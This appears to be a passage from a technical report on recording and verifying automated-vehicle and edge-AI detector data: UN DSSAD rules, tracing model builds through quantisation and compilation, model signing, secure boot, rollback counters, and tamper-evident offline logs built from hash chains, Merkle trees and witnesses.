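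That window would have captured the most important images in Key Largo, since even the earliest detection that the plaintiffs claimed came less than four seconds before impact. It would not have covered most of the 75 seconds during which, according to Tesla's expert, the driver was overriding the system, so investigators would have had to rely on the flags for that period. If the recorder stores the frames that the detector received, the images can also reveal the frozen camera from the truck example, because four seconds of identical pictures would contradict a recorded speed of 36 kilometres an hour.

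Chen and Hynd expect the rules to set a retention period and require protection against tampering. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, reports that the draft global text protects the data against unauthorised access or manipulation. Manufacturers must also make the data retrievable in standard formats and supply the information needed to interpret them. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, retrieval should use an interface that follows a publicly available standard, whether the data are on the vehicle or elsewhere. These provisions directly address Riso's problem, but "elsewhere" can mean the manufacturer's own servers, where Tesla lost track of the Key Largo snapshot.

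A flag also needs a link to the software that produced it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the rule for driver-assistance systems, has a section on software identification. Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires that investigators be able to identify the software present at each recorded event. The identifier in such schemes is usually a version label assigned by the manufacturer, which would be wrong after the truck's half-finished update.

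The United Nations (2026) formally notified countries of Regulation No. 185 on 30 July and gave them six months to object. The regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of them do. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported in June that it should enter into force in about a month. The global technical regulation has no direct effect on national law. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country should start a process to adopt some or all of it, or give written notice of why it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own regulations.

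### Too much data, or too little

CLEPA, the association of European automotive suppliers, welcomed the UN rules but objected to the volume of data. Its *Shaping the standard* warns that mandatory storage of non-essential data would raise cloud costs, complicate vehicle designs and delay compliance. Chen and Hynd had tried to limit that burden by asking collision investigators to separate essential data from data that would be nice to have.

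By a rough calculation, storing the image window is probably not the main problem. Fourteen seconds at 30 frames a second is 420 frames, or 42 megabytes per camera at 100 kilobytes a frame. A vehicle with eight cameras could store a hundred such events in about 34 gigabytes. Higher resolution or a trigger that goes off at every hard stop would require more storage.

OICA and CLEPA, which represent carmakers and suppliers, argue in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026) that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash and too sensitive a trigger for data that a vehicle must store for several months. They prefer to start recording when the vehicle detects a collision or, optionally, when its restraint systems, such as airbags, respond.

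Deceleration is a poor indicator of collisions, and it can also miss real ones. A 40-tonne lorry that hits an 80-kilogram pedestrian at 50 kilometres an hour slows by only about 0.1 kilometres an hour. But a collision trigger depends on the vehicle detecting the collision. If it uses the same perception software that missed the pedestrian, it could miss the impact as well, and there would be no detailed recording. A trigger limited to collisions also excludes hard-braking near misses, which Chen and Hynd wanted the dataset to help explain and which the draft standard for an ethical black box covers. A separate impact sensor might work better than either trigger alone.

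Nobody seems to have good figures for the total cost. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, points to the acknowledgement in the global regulation's preamble that quantitative cost data are lacking. The Alliance supports the regulation but worries about lawsuits. It argues that DSSAD data, together with safety documents and incident reports, would give plaintiffs an extensive body of evidence under broad American disclosure rules. That is probably true, and providing such evidence is much of the reason for having a recorder. Tesla was sued in Florida even though data were missing, and it relied on recorder data to defend itself in the von Ohain case.

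Consumer Reports (2026) wants incident reports to American regulators to give more context, including whether the system was operating outside its intended conditions, whether it had asked a person to intervene, and whether anyone was assisting remotely. These comments concern the reports, not the recorder, but if a DSSAD stored the first two facts, the regulator could compare them with the company's report.

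### The privacy cost of camera input

EU data-protection law requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. Seven seconds of video before a collision may show the faces and number plates of uninvolved people. A recorder that saved every frame in case of a later dispute would be difficult to defend under those principles. Recording only around a triggering event is easier to justify, but it leaves out whatever happened earlier.

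The older rule for crash recorders, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 160* (2021), avoids much of the problem by excluding the vehicle identification number, location, driver information, and the date and time. This protects the driver, but investigators need other evidence to show which car a record came from and when the crash happened. Without a date and time, the record cannot support the sixth claim, that the time is right.

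The DSSAD stores times, and the UN guidance relies on restricting access to them, so it is important to decide who may see the data. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft allows access for "authorized entities" without defining them or specifying the legal process they must follow. It also objects to making location data available through the vehicle's infotainment system, where other users of the car might see it. A clearer list of authorised bodies would answer the first complaint without reducing what is recorded.

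Lower image resolution would protect passers-by too, but investigators need to see what the vehicle could have seen. Autonomous Vehicle Tech Expo's *DSSAD image resolution for ADS incident investigation* (2026), the abstract of a talk given in June, describes the necessary resolution as an open question in the UN discussions. A reduced image might show a person on the road, but it would not be the detector's exact input, so investigators could not use it to reproduce the detector's score. Storing only a hash of the full frame would reveal nothing useful about passers-by, but a hash can only confirm a frame that still exists elsewhere.

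### Duties to log and duties to make logs verifiable

European law already requires verifiable records from the tachograph, a simpler device than an edge AI system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2016/799 Annex IC* (2016) defines downloading data from a lorry's tachograph as copying them together with a digital signature. An inspector can therefore check that the copy is genuine without relying on the haulier, although a signature would not have exposed the magnet in the Spanish case.

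The UN rules require protection against manipulation, but Article 12 does not, and neither does the ISO draft as VDE summarises it. A manufacturer can provide this protection with locked memory or access controls, but a verifier would then have to trust that these had worked and that nobody with authorised access had changed the data. To detect tampering independently, the verifier needs evidence it can test, such as a signature from a key that the manufacturer cannot use, or a hash of the log that an outside party received before the dispute began.

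In countries with type approval, regulators examine the recorder's design and audit the manufacturer's safety management. This is a real safeguard, but it applies to a type of vehicle and a company's procedures, while an investigator has to judge one log from one vehicle. An approved recorder can still hold a log with 90 records missing. Lawmakers could require that outsiders be able to detect a change or a gap in a log, and let the manufacturer choose the method, since cheap devices may lack secure hardware or a steady connection. Without such a requirement, a company can satisfy Article 12 with a complete log that nobody else can check.

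## Identifying the model that was installed

The label "version 12" in a record of the haul truck's detector usually covers several related files. Engineers have to convert a trained model before a small computer can use it, so the file on the truck differs from the one that training produced. Comparing the hashes of two files doesn't show whether one came from the other. Unless somebody documents that link, investigators can't tell which test results apply to the file in the wrecked truck.

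### From trained weights to a file on the truck

Training produces a file of weights stored as 32-bit numbers. Suppose the manufacturer tested this file on its 10,000 staged obstacles. Engineers then compress the weights to 8-bit numbers (quantisation), compile the result for the truck's chip, package it with other software and send it over the air. Every step produces different bytes, and therefore a different hash.

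| Step | Resulting file | What affects its contents, besides the model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 32-bit weights | Training data, code, settings |
| Compression | 8-bit model | Conversion tool, sample inputs for calibration |
| Compilation | Program for one type of chip | Compiler version, chip, choices during the build |
| Packaging | Update for the truck | Preprocessing code, thresholds, runtime library |

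In simple 8-bit quantisation, a value $x$ inside the network becomes the whole number $q = \mathrm{round}(x/s)$, between −127 and 127, where $s$ is the size of one step. To choose $s$, engineers run the model on a few hundred sample inputs, called the calibration set, and record the largest value. If it is 6.35, $s$ is 0.05, and 1.23 and 1.27 both become 25. With another calibration set, the largest value might be 5.08, so $s$ would be 0.04 and the same two values would become 31 and 32. Two builds from the same weights can therefore have different hashes and sometimes give different answers.

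In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted five public models with four common tools and compared each converted model's decisions with the original's. All 34 conversions that strictly kept 32-bit precision reproduced every decision. An 8-bit build of ResNet 50, a standard image classifier, lost only 0.15 percentage points of accuracy but changed 4.07 percent of its decisions on 7,854 images. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, so accuracy barely changed. Two builds calibrated on different samples made different decisions on 3.44 percent of the images. These results show that similar accuracy is poor evidence that two builds behave the same way. The work is a single-author preprint on classifiers, and its phone software ran on PC-type processors, so the rates may not carry over to a detector on a truck.

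For detectors, the braking threshold matters too. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) compared a ship detector before and after quantisation. False alarms made up no larger a share of the converted model's detections, but the share of ships it found fell by about 8 percentage points because its lower confidence scores put more ships below the threshold. A similar drop on the truck would add about 800 misses to a test in which the 32-bit weights missed three obstacles. Lowering the threshold might recover some of these obstacles but would cause unnecessary braking, so engineers would have to choose a new threshold for the converted file.

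Some failures are obvious. In *CucumberVision at the Edge* (2026), a quantised detector returned no detections because the coordinates and scores in its output shared a single scale. If coordinates run to 640 and scores only to 1, a step large enough for the coordinates rounds every score to zero. A file that runs but performs badly is worse for an investigator. *Embedded Bi-Temporal Building Damage Assessment for On-Board Data Reduction* (2026) reports that one model lost 3.24 points on a standard detection score when moved to a small NVIDIA computer, apparently because of a bug in one operation. The compiled file still loaded, ran and produced detections. A simpler model lost only 0.31 points on the same computer, even at 8 bits.

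Compiling the same model twice can give different files. NVIDIA's compiler, TensorRT, times several implementations of each layer on the chip and keeps the fastest. According to NVIDIA's *How TensorRT Works*, noise in the timing can change which one it picks from one build to the next, and the implementations add numbers in different orders, which slightly alters the output. *Apple Neural Engine* (2026), however, found that two compilations of the same model for Apple's M1 chip gave outputs identical to the last bit.

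By default, a compiled TensorRT file also works only with the device type and library version it was built for. NVIDIA's *Engine Compatibility* adds that its vehicle and embedded platforms, DRIVE OS and JetPack, don't support files that work across device types. A fleet with three types of computer and two library versions would need six compiled files for one model. If the manufacturer compiles them in advance, it can publish all six hashes. If each device compiles its own file instead, nobody knows the hash until the file is built, and a verifier has to rely on the device's own report of which model it compiled. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a field pilot that compiled on the device for one of its platforms.

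### A signed manifest

For each conversion, the engineers can sign a short statement $\mathrm{Sign}_k(h_{\text{in}}, h_{\text{out}}, t)$, where $k$ is the secret key, $h_{\text{in}}$ and $h_{\text{out}}$ are the hashes of the files before and after, and $t$ describes the tool, its version and its settings. They collect these statements in a manifest. An investigator hashes the compiled file from the truck, finds the statement with that output hash, takes its input hash and repeats the search until reaching the file that the manufacturer tested. *TinyMLOps* argues that model repositories need to track these relationships anyway, since a change to the base model means redoing every conversion.

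The chain shows which conversions separate the tested file from the installed one, but test results for one don't establish how the other performs. The manufacturer should therefore repeat its tests on the compiled files. If that costs too much, Rane offers a cheaper check for damage. He picked the 200 training images on which the original model came closest to giving a different answer. At least one of these 200 answers changed in each of the 40 image-model conversions that altered 0.5 percent or more of decisions overall, and none changed in the exact 32-bit conversions. A random set of 200 images detected 95 percent of those 40 conversions. At 30 frames a second, the truck could run such a set in seven seconds after an update and compare its answers with those the same file gave at the factory.

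The model's hash also doesn't fully describe the detector. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) recommends versioning the whole pipeline, including preprocessing constants, quantisation settings, thresholds and the code that interprets the output. If somebody raises the truck's braking threshold from 0.5 to 0.95, the truck will ignore a parked pickup that scores 0.91, although the model file hasn't changed. Rane describes a similar problem with LiteRT, a converter that can return scores as 8-bit codes. A program that reads a code as an ordinary number might receive 105 instead of 0.91. The manifest should also name the runtime library, the calibration set and the camera's image-processing software. Differences in image processing can change a model's predictions from one device to another, according to work cited in *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026).

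### Model signing and bills of materials

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has published a common format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer hashes every file in the model, signs a list of the hashes and stores it separately, so the model stays unchanged. To verify the model, the truck recomputes the hashes, compares them with the list and checks the signature. It can do this without a network if it already holds the manufacturer's public key.

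Signers can also use Sigstore, which issues a short-lived certificate tied to the signer's online identity. According to OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), Sigstore records every signing in a public log. The log would make it hard for a manufacturer to sign a substitute manifest after a collision and pass it off as an old one.

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, had experimented with automatic signing by July 2025, according to OpenSSF. These signatures protect a model on its way from publisher to developer. NVIDIA's worked example verifies a dashcam detector in ONNX, a format for exchanging models between tools. A developer who then compiles the detector for a truck gets a new file, which NVIDIA's signature doesn't cover. The OpenSSF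 format reserves space for extra fields, but Maruseac and colleagues listed support for them as future work. Meanwhile, a manufacturer can put its statements about the conversion in a separate file and sign that file together with the model.

A bill of materials for AI is a machine-readable list of what went into a system, such as the base model, datasets and software libraries. Two common formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Sharif, in an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, objects that these formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic verification. Signing the list along with the model would reveal later changes, but not entries that were already false when the list was signed.

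Many developers don't provide even the unsigned information. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, a large public repository. Only 29.6 percent named a base model, and only 7.1 percent named their training datasets. Some models have no base model to name. Many are presumably hobby projects, so suppliers of safety-critical systems may do better. Signing is uncommon even for ordinary code, where the tools are older. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that developers had correctly signed 33 percent of 869,437 code changes, and that fewer than 20 percent of the developers had signed any.

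There is much less evidence from deployed devices. *Edge AI Software Supply Chain Visibility* (Tzoumas, 2026), which draws partly on interviews, describes how optimising a model after inspection leaves a device running a different file from the one reviewers saw. Latent AI, which published the paper, sells software for edge AI, so the account needs independent confirmation. Nobody seems to have measured how many edge devices check a model's signature before loading it.

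### Tying test results to a hash

The manufacturer writes the manifest, so a reader has to trust the manufacturer when the manifest lists, for example, that version 12 missed three obstacles in 10,000. *LAMINATOR* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) uses trusted hardware to sign such statements instead. The test program runs inside a trusted execution environment, hashes the model $M$ and the test data $D$ as it loads them, and calculates the accuracy $A$. The hardware then signs $h(M)$, $h(D)$ and $A$ together with a hash of the test program. A verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate and confirms that the program is on an approved list, without needing to see the model or the data. Other programs can produce similar statements about a model's fairness, its training data or a single inference.

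Hashing and signing add very little time to a whole test run. Testing a 59-megabyte face classifier on an Intel server took 22 minutes, and hashing and signing added 1.27 seconds. Across six models, producing accuracy statements never added more than 0.35 percent to the test time. The baseline was the same test running inside the protected environment, so these figures exclude any slowdown from the environment itself.

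Signing every inference in hardware would use most of the time the truck has for each frame. Each signature took 23 to 32 milliseconds, and the truck has only 33 milliseconds per frame. Total overhead ranged from 40 percent to almost 4,000 percent of the inference time. Duddu and colleagues reduced this to between 17 and 117 percent by using the hardware to certify a software key once, then signing each result with that key. Much of the remaining overhead came from hashing the model again for every inference. Hashing it once at start-up would avoid that, provided that nothing could alter the model in memory afterwards.

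A manufacturer could still pick easy obstacles for the test, so Duddu and colleagues rely on an outside certifier to vouch for the test data. Converting the model also changes its hash, so a statement about the 32-bit weights does not match the truck's compiled file. To get a statement about the compiled file, the manufacturer would have to run the test on the truck's type of chip, which may not have a suitable protected environment.

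### Secure and measured boot

When a device with secure boot starts, permanent code in its chip checks the signature on the next program before running it. Each program then checks the one after it, up to the operating system. If a check fails, the device stops. Measured boot records what starts without blocking anything. Each program hashes the next, and a security chip combines the hash $h$ with the current value of a register: $R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}}, h)$. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, so an altered program leaves a trace that lasts until the next restart. The chip can also sign the register's value for an outsider, which is a form of remote attestation.

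With secure boot alone, investigators would know that the truck had started approved software, but not which version. Measured boot would identify the version, but on its own it would not have stopped the truck from starting with malware. A manufacturer can use both. The checks often end with the operating system, but the detector is a data file that loads later, so the program that loads it has to check the model's signature and add its hash to the register. This would expose the half-finished update, in which the model was labelled version 12 but the weights were still version 11.

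A truck that works around the clock may go weeks without a restart, so its software should repeat the check whenever it loads a model. OpenSSF also recommends checking signatures each time somebody uses a model. The delay should be acceptable, since hashing 59 megabytes took about a tenth of a second on Duddu and colleagues' server. The check also protects the truck, because a compiled TensorRT file contains executable code. NVIDIA warns that loading one from an untrusted source amounts to running untrusted software.

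### Updates for a truck that is mostly offline

At one megabit a second, the truck can download 75 megabytes in its ten minutes of daily contact, or roughly one update. A truck that spends three weeks under repair may miss several updates. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* describes mixed fleets as normal and notes that embedded hardware can stay in service for more than five years. Even a new runtime library can change the installed file. By default, a compiled TensorRT file won't load under a different library version, and NVIDIA tells developers to rebuild their 8-bit calibration tables for each new version. The manufacturer's release dates are therefore weak evidence of what a particular truck was running. It would be better for the truck itself to record the time of each installation, the old and new hashes, and whether the update finished.

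Withdrawing a model is harder than releasing one. Suppose the manufacturer discovers that version 12 misses pickups at dusk and revokes it just after a truck has left the workshop. The truck will use version 12 for almost another day. The manufacturer could issue approvals that expire after, say, three days without renewal, but then a broken antenna could stop or slow a truck that otherwise works. Anyone who can set the clock back could also extend an approval. Whether or not approvals expire, the truck should log when it last received the list of revoked models, so that investigators can tell whether the operator ignored a recall or the truck never received it.

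An attacker, or an operator who dislikes how often the new version brakes, might also reinstall version 11. Its signature is still valid, because releasing a newer version doesn't invalidate it. The usual defence is a version counter. Every signed manifest contains a number, and the device stores the highest number it has accepted in hardware that can only count upwards. It rejects any manifest with a lower number.

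The counter has to be in protected hardware. If it were stored on the disk, anyone who restored an old copy of the disk would also restore the old counter. Some chips count by permanently blowing fuses, which eventually run out, so manufacturers may increment the counter only for serious security fixes. The truck can then be rolled back to any version released since the last increment. A truck that never received version 13 will also keep accepting version 12, because its counter hasn't changed.

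Counters also complicate legitimate rollbacks. If version 13 is worse than version 11, the manufacturer has to sign the old weights again under number 14. A higher number then no longer means a newer model, though the hash still identifies the weights correctly. A counter also can't prevent rollbacks by a manufacturer that holds the signing key, because the manufacturer can give any file a higher number.

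Suppose that after the collision, investigators find a compiled file on the truck's disk, trace its hash to the tested weights, and confirm that the truck loaded it at six that morning. The record for 14:03:07 contains a score of 0.12. The file's signature would be valid whether that score came from this file, a lighter backup model, an old copy left in memory after an update, or a program that wrote 0.12 without running any model.

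## Keeping a tamper-evident log without a network connection

A log can make it very hard for anyone to change the score recorded at 14:03:07 from 0.12 to 0.91 afterwards, but it can't show which program wrote the score. The usual methods combine hashes, secret keys and occasional contact with an outsider. They differ mainly in what an attacker can still change between contacts. That interval matters a great deal for the haul truck, which has a connection for only ten minutes a day.

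### Hash chains

A logger builds a hash chain by storing with every record a hash that covers both the record and the previous hash:

$$h(n) = H(\text{record } n,\ h(n-1))$$

Changing record 5 changes $h(5)$, which changes $h(6)$ and every hash after it. A verifier with a trustworthy copy of the latest hash, which is only 32 bytes, can recompute the chain and detect any edit, gap or change of order in a whole day of records.

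Without that copy, a hash chain offers almost no protection, because anyone who controls the truck's computer can edit record 5 and recompute every later hash. Recomputing the hashes for 2.6 million records would take a laptop a few seconds.

### Keys that the truck erases

Schneier and Kelsey's changing keys make this kind of rewriting detectable. The truck starts with a key $A(0)$ that it shares with a trusted computer, for example at the mine inspectorate. It computes a tag $z(n)$ for each record, then replaces the key with its hash:

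$$z(n) = \mathrm{MAC}(A(n),\ h(n)), \qquad A(n+1) = H(A(n))$$

A message authentication code (MAC) works like a signature, except that the verifier needs the secret key that produced it. An intruder who takes over the truck at noon finds only the noon key and can't compute the morning's keys from it, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. The intruder can delete the morning's records but can't write replacements with valid tags.

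Schneier and Kelsey assume that the machine can permanently erase old keys from short-term memory. But the truck has to save its key on a storage chip so that it survives a power cut, and deleted data can stay on such a chip for years, as the Florida crash snapshot did. The truck also has to compute each tag immediately. Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) explain in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* that if a logger queues its records for later processing, an intruder has a short time in which to alter them.

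Even if the old keys have been deleted, investigators may not know which records were written before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey concede that an intruder could leave the old records alone and add plausible new ones, or stage a fake break-in hours after the real one. If the log shows a break-in at 15:00, the intruder may still have written the record for 14:03:07.

Checking only the latest hash and tag can also miss edits that earlier tags would reveal. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* describes an attack that would work as follows on the truck. An intruder breaks in at noon, edits the records from 10:00 and recomputes the hash chain, then uses the noon key to make valid tags for everything from noon onwards. An inspector who sends only the latest hash and tag to the trusted computer will find that they match. The tags from 10:00 to noon no longer match their hashes,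 but someone would have to check them one by one to find out. A day's tags alone take up 83 MB, so the inspector would probably need a copy of the disk.

The trusted computer is also a weak point, because a thief could copy $A(0)$ from it. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures and calls it far more practical. With signatures, a verifier needs only a public key, but they take more computation than tags.

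### Merkle trees

Proving that a record belongs under the latest hash in a hash chain requires going through everything between them. Crosby and Wallach report in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that this proof can take up to 800 MB for a log of 80 million events, while their tree-based prototype needs 3 KB.

A Merkle tree hashes the records, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one value, the root, is left. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), a specification for public logs of website certificates, gives an example with seven records, $d_0$ to $d_6$. To prove that $d_3$ is in the log, the logger sends $d_3$ and an inclusion proof made up of three hashes: the hash of $d_2$, the combined hash of $d_0$ and $d_1$, and the combined hash of $d_4$, $d_5$ and $d_6$. The verifier hashes $d_3$ and combines the result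 with each of the three in turn. If the final value equals the root, $d_3$ was in the log when the logger computed that root.

The number of hashes grows by one each time the log doubles. For the truck's 2.6 million daily records, it is $\lceil \log_2 2{,}592{,}000 \rceil = 22$ hashes, or 704 bytes.

A consistency proof shows that a log has grown without changes to its earlier records. In the same example, if a verifier already has the root for the first three records, four hashes are enough to reproduce both that root and the root for all seven, so the first three records must be unchanged. If the truck used one tree for a year, the tree would hold about 946 million records, and a consistency proof would need at most 31 hashes, less than 1 KB. The inspectorate could store a single root and still check every day that the truck had not rewritten any older records.

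A small computer should have no trouble building such a tree. In *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments*, Yağız, Horasan and Yurttakal (2026) processed about 134,000 records a second in a log of 100,000. The truck produces 30 a second, so a chip a thousand times slower would keep up. However, they tested on a workstation with 32 GB of memory and left trials on small ARM boards to future work. Their program also rebuilds the whole tree after every batch, which would take longer as the truck's log grew during the day. Proofs of 14 hashes took up about 1,006 bytes on average instead of the necessary 448, because the program stored each hash in at least 64 bytes.

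Yağız and colleagues also altered between 1 and 50 percent of the records in a log of 10,000, and the program identified every altered record with no false alarms. The mathematics guarantees this result if the root is safe, so the test mainly checks the code. That check was useful because an earlier version of the code had counted every altered record twice and reported an accuracy above 100 percent.

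### Four false logs that pass every check

Suppose somebody reaches the wrecked truck at 14:10 and deletes the last 90 records. The remaining log ends at 14:03:04, and all its hashes and tags are valid. It looks like the log of a computer that lost power three seconds before the impact. Ma and Tsudik call this a truncation attack and show that Schneier and Kelsey's method doesn't detect it while the records are still on the machine, unless the verifier knows how many there should be. Logging at a fixed rate would supply that number, but Ma and Tsudik point out that most systems log events, which come at uneven intervals. The truck's detector runs at a fixed rate, so an hour of work should leave 108,000 records, and a lower count would expose a gap in the middle of a shift. The count doesn't help after a collision, because the collision itself can stop the logging.

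Ma and Tsudik address this by combining every tag into one running value and erasing the individual tags. To shorten the log undetected, an intruder would need the running value from an earlier moment, which no longer exists. However, a single damaged record, which is likely after a crash, makes the entire log fail the check without showing where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues therefore store a copy of the running value from time to time, so that a verifier can narrow down the location of the damage. They encrypt the copies because an intruder who could read an old one could cut the log back to match it.

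Restoring an old copy of the disk also defeats the running value. If someone copied the disk at 06:10, the records, key and running value on that copy are consistent with each other. After the collision, that person can restore the copy, set the clock to 06:10 and run the logger on footage of an empty road, and nothing on the disk will show that it's a copy.

A manufacturer that controls the software can also keep two logs from the start, one with a score of 0.12 and one with 0.91. Both have valid hashes, tags and roots, so after the collision the manufacturer can produce whichever log is more useful to it.

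Finally, the truck may record something false in the first place, as it did with the frozen camera. In the message that Travis H. quotes, Kelsey warns that such logs work only if the machine is still trustworthy when it writes them.

### Anchors and witnesses

Anchoring, such as the truck's daily commitment to the inspectorate, solves the first two problems for records made before the anchor. But if the last anchor dates from 06:10, it doesn't cover the about 850,000 records logged in the almost eight hours before the collision. With one anchor a day and no other protection, up to a day of records can disappear unnoticed.

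A short, slow connection has enough bandwidth to upload a day's roots. Each signed root takes 96 bytes, 32 for the hash and 64 for the signature, so one root a minute is 138 kB a day. At 100 kilobits a second, the truck can upload 7.5 MB in ten minutes, and the day's roots take 11 seconds. The day's full log, 518 MB at 200 bytes a record, would take eleven and a half hours.

However, sending 1,440 roots together at 06:00 protects the log no sooner than sending one. The extra roots help an investigator narrow a problem down to the minute, but an attacker could have recomputed all of them at 05:59. To shorten the exposed period, the truck has to send each root immediately after computing it. That requires only 13 bits a second on average, so a radio link far too slow to carry the log would be enough.

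*The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes a format for this arrangement. It is an individual draft from August, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force and still a work in progress. The records stay on the device, and only signed checkpoints leave it. Each checkpoint contains the number of records, a commitment to all of them, the same two values from the previous checkpoint, and the time. The producer must also declare the longest interval between checkpoints, so that a missing one can be noticed. The truck would have to declare about 24 hours, so three weeks in the repair shop would appear as 21 missing checkpoints, which someone would have to explain.

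The party that receives a checkpoint is called a witness. In Mih's scheme, a witness that vouches for continuity compares the new checkpoint's "previous" values with the last checkpoint it accepted. If they differ, it must refuse the new checkpoint and treat the mismatch as evidence of tampering. This rule is strict for a truck working in a mine. If the truck's disk fails and a technician restores yesterday's backup, the truck may fail the check even though nobody has tampered with the log. The operator would then need a way to start a new log and document the reason.

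One witness can't rule out a second version of the log. Laurie and colleagues admit that a log can evade their auditing by showing different clients different versions of itself. According to *tlog cosignature*, a specification for witnesses' signatures, clients can protect themselves by requiring signatures from several witnesses. But Sigsum (2022), a transparency-log project, explains in a mailing-list post that a witness's signature doesn't exclude a split log and only shows that nobody has presented one to that witness.

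All the truck's messages go through the workshop's network, which the operator runs. An operator that also controlled the signing key could send one version of the log to the inspectorate and another to its insurer, and neither would notice unless they compared roots. Crosby and Wallach call for auditors to make this kind of comparison. Mih adds that a witness run by the producer is only a replica, and that no number of witnesses can prove that a log is the producer's only one.

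Witnesses also don't store the records themselves. If fire destroys the truck, the inspectorate can prove how many records existed at the last checkpoint but can't tell what any of them contained.

### Counters and neighbouring trucks

A hardware counter can protect the log between contacts. Each minute, a security chip raises the counter by one and signs its value together with the latest root. If someone restores the disk to its 06:10 state, the newest root on the disk might be number 5,000 while the chip's counter is at 5,473. The verifier can compare the two numbers and detect that 473 roots are missing.

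The chip must sign the counter value, because compromised software could report any number. The counter also has to withstand about 526,000 increases a year, which rules out counters that blow a fuse each time. An owner with tools and time might still attack the chip. Crosby and Wallach prefer auditing to trusted hardware because such hardware has to withstand an attacker with complete physical access. Auditing is harder to rely on for a truck that connects to an auditor once a day.

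In this example, the counter also leaves the most important records unprotected. The 90 records before the impact start at 14:03:04, after the last root at 14:03:00, so someone could delete them without creating any conflict with the counter. Making one root a second would reduce the number of unprotected records to 30. Uploading all those roots would take 8.3 MB a day, more than the connection carries, but the truck could store them and upload only the latest. It could also make an extra root whenever it brakes hard or detects an impact, if it has enough backup power to finish.

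Nearby machines can serve as witnesses too. Schneier and Kelsey describe how two devices exchange their latest hashes and each writes the other's into its own log. If the truck meets another at the ore crusher every 20 minutes, the exposed period falls from a day to 20 minutes. To hide a rollback, an attacker would also have to alter the other truck's log and the logs of any trucks it had since met.

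This works well against an intruder who has taken over one truck, but much less well against the operator or the manufacturer, who may control the entire fleet. A fuel supplier's tanker or a contractor's excavator would be a better partner, as long as its owner keeps the hashes and has no stake in the outcome.

Schneier and Kelsey suggest ways to start a log without any data link, such as sending disks by courier or reading a hash, shortened to 20 digits, over the telephone. A shift supervisor could also read out the truck's latest root by radio. An intruder would need about $10^{20}$ attempts to match 20 digits the supervisor had already read out. A manufacturer preparing two logs in advance would need only about $10^{10}$ attempts to make their 20 digits match, which is easy for a modern computer. Reading out 40 digits would raise the manufacturer's figure to $10^{20}$.

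### Establishing the time offline

Hashes fix the order of records but not when the truck made them. Two contacts with the inspectorate can set limits on that time. At 06:10, the inspectorate sends a fresh random number, which the truck writes into its log. Nobody could have predicted this number, so every later record in the chain must be newer than 06:10. At 06:00 the next morning, the inspectorate receives the new root, and every record under that root must already exist. The collision record therefore dates from within those 23 hours and 50 minutes, whatever the truck's clock showed. Mih likewise says that a record can carry any time but can't be newer than the first witnessed checkpoint that covers it.

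Within those limits, investigators depend on the truck's own clock. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, and a truck travelling at 36 kilometres an hour covers 17 metres in that time. When the truck reconnects to the network, it should log the clock's error before correcting it, so that investigators can estimate how far off the clock was at 14:03.

The truck should also log the number of clock ticks since the computer started, a count that software can't reset. If someone sets the clock back an hour, the tick count keeps rising, and the two no longer match from that record on. A restart sets the count to zero, so measuring the gap after a power cut depends on a battery-powered clock.

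Satellite navigation supplies accurate time without a network connection, and an open pit usually has a clear view of the sky. But the signals are weak, and someone with a transmitter can jam or imitate them. The truck should record both satellite time and its own clock's time, because a sudden difference between them is evidence that at least one is wrong.

A device can check its clock against those of other machines. When two devices exchange hashes under Schneier and Kelsey's method, they also exchange the time. If the difference is too large, the receiving device logs an error with both times. If the pickup also has a recorder, the impact should appear in both logs, and the two timestamps should show how far apart the clocks were at that moment.

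### What to keep when the disk is full

Schneier and Kelsey assume that storage never runs out. That is nearly true for the truck's records but not for its camera frames, which take up about 1 MB each when stored losslessly. The table shows how long a 1 TB disk would last, assuming the event recorder triggers 20 times a day and uses the 14-second window from the UN rules.

| What the truck keeps | Data per day | Time until 1 TB is full | What it loses |
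|---|---|---|---|
| Every 200-byte record | 518 MB | 5.3 years | All images |
| Every frame | 2.6 TB | 9.3 hours | Everything older |
| One frame a second | 86 GB | 11.6 days | Most of the sequence before a collision |
| 14 seconds of frames around each trigger | 8.4 GB | 119 days | Failures that trip no trigger |

A ring buffer keeps every frame and overwrites the oldest when the disk is full. This preserves the footage of an accident if somebody knows about it and stops the truck. If the truck only scrapes the pickup at 14:03 and carries on working, the frames are overwritten by about 23:20, before the driver finds the dent the next morning.

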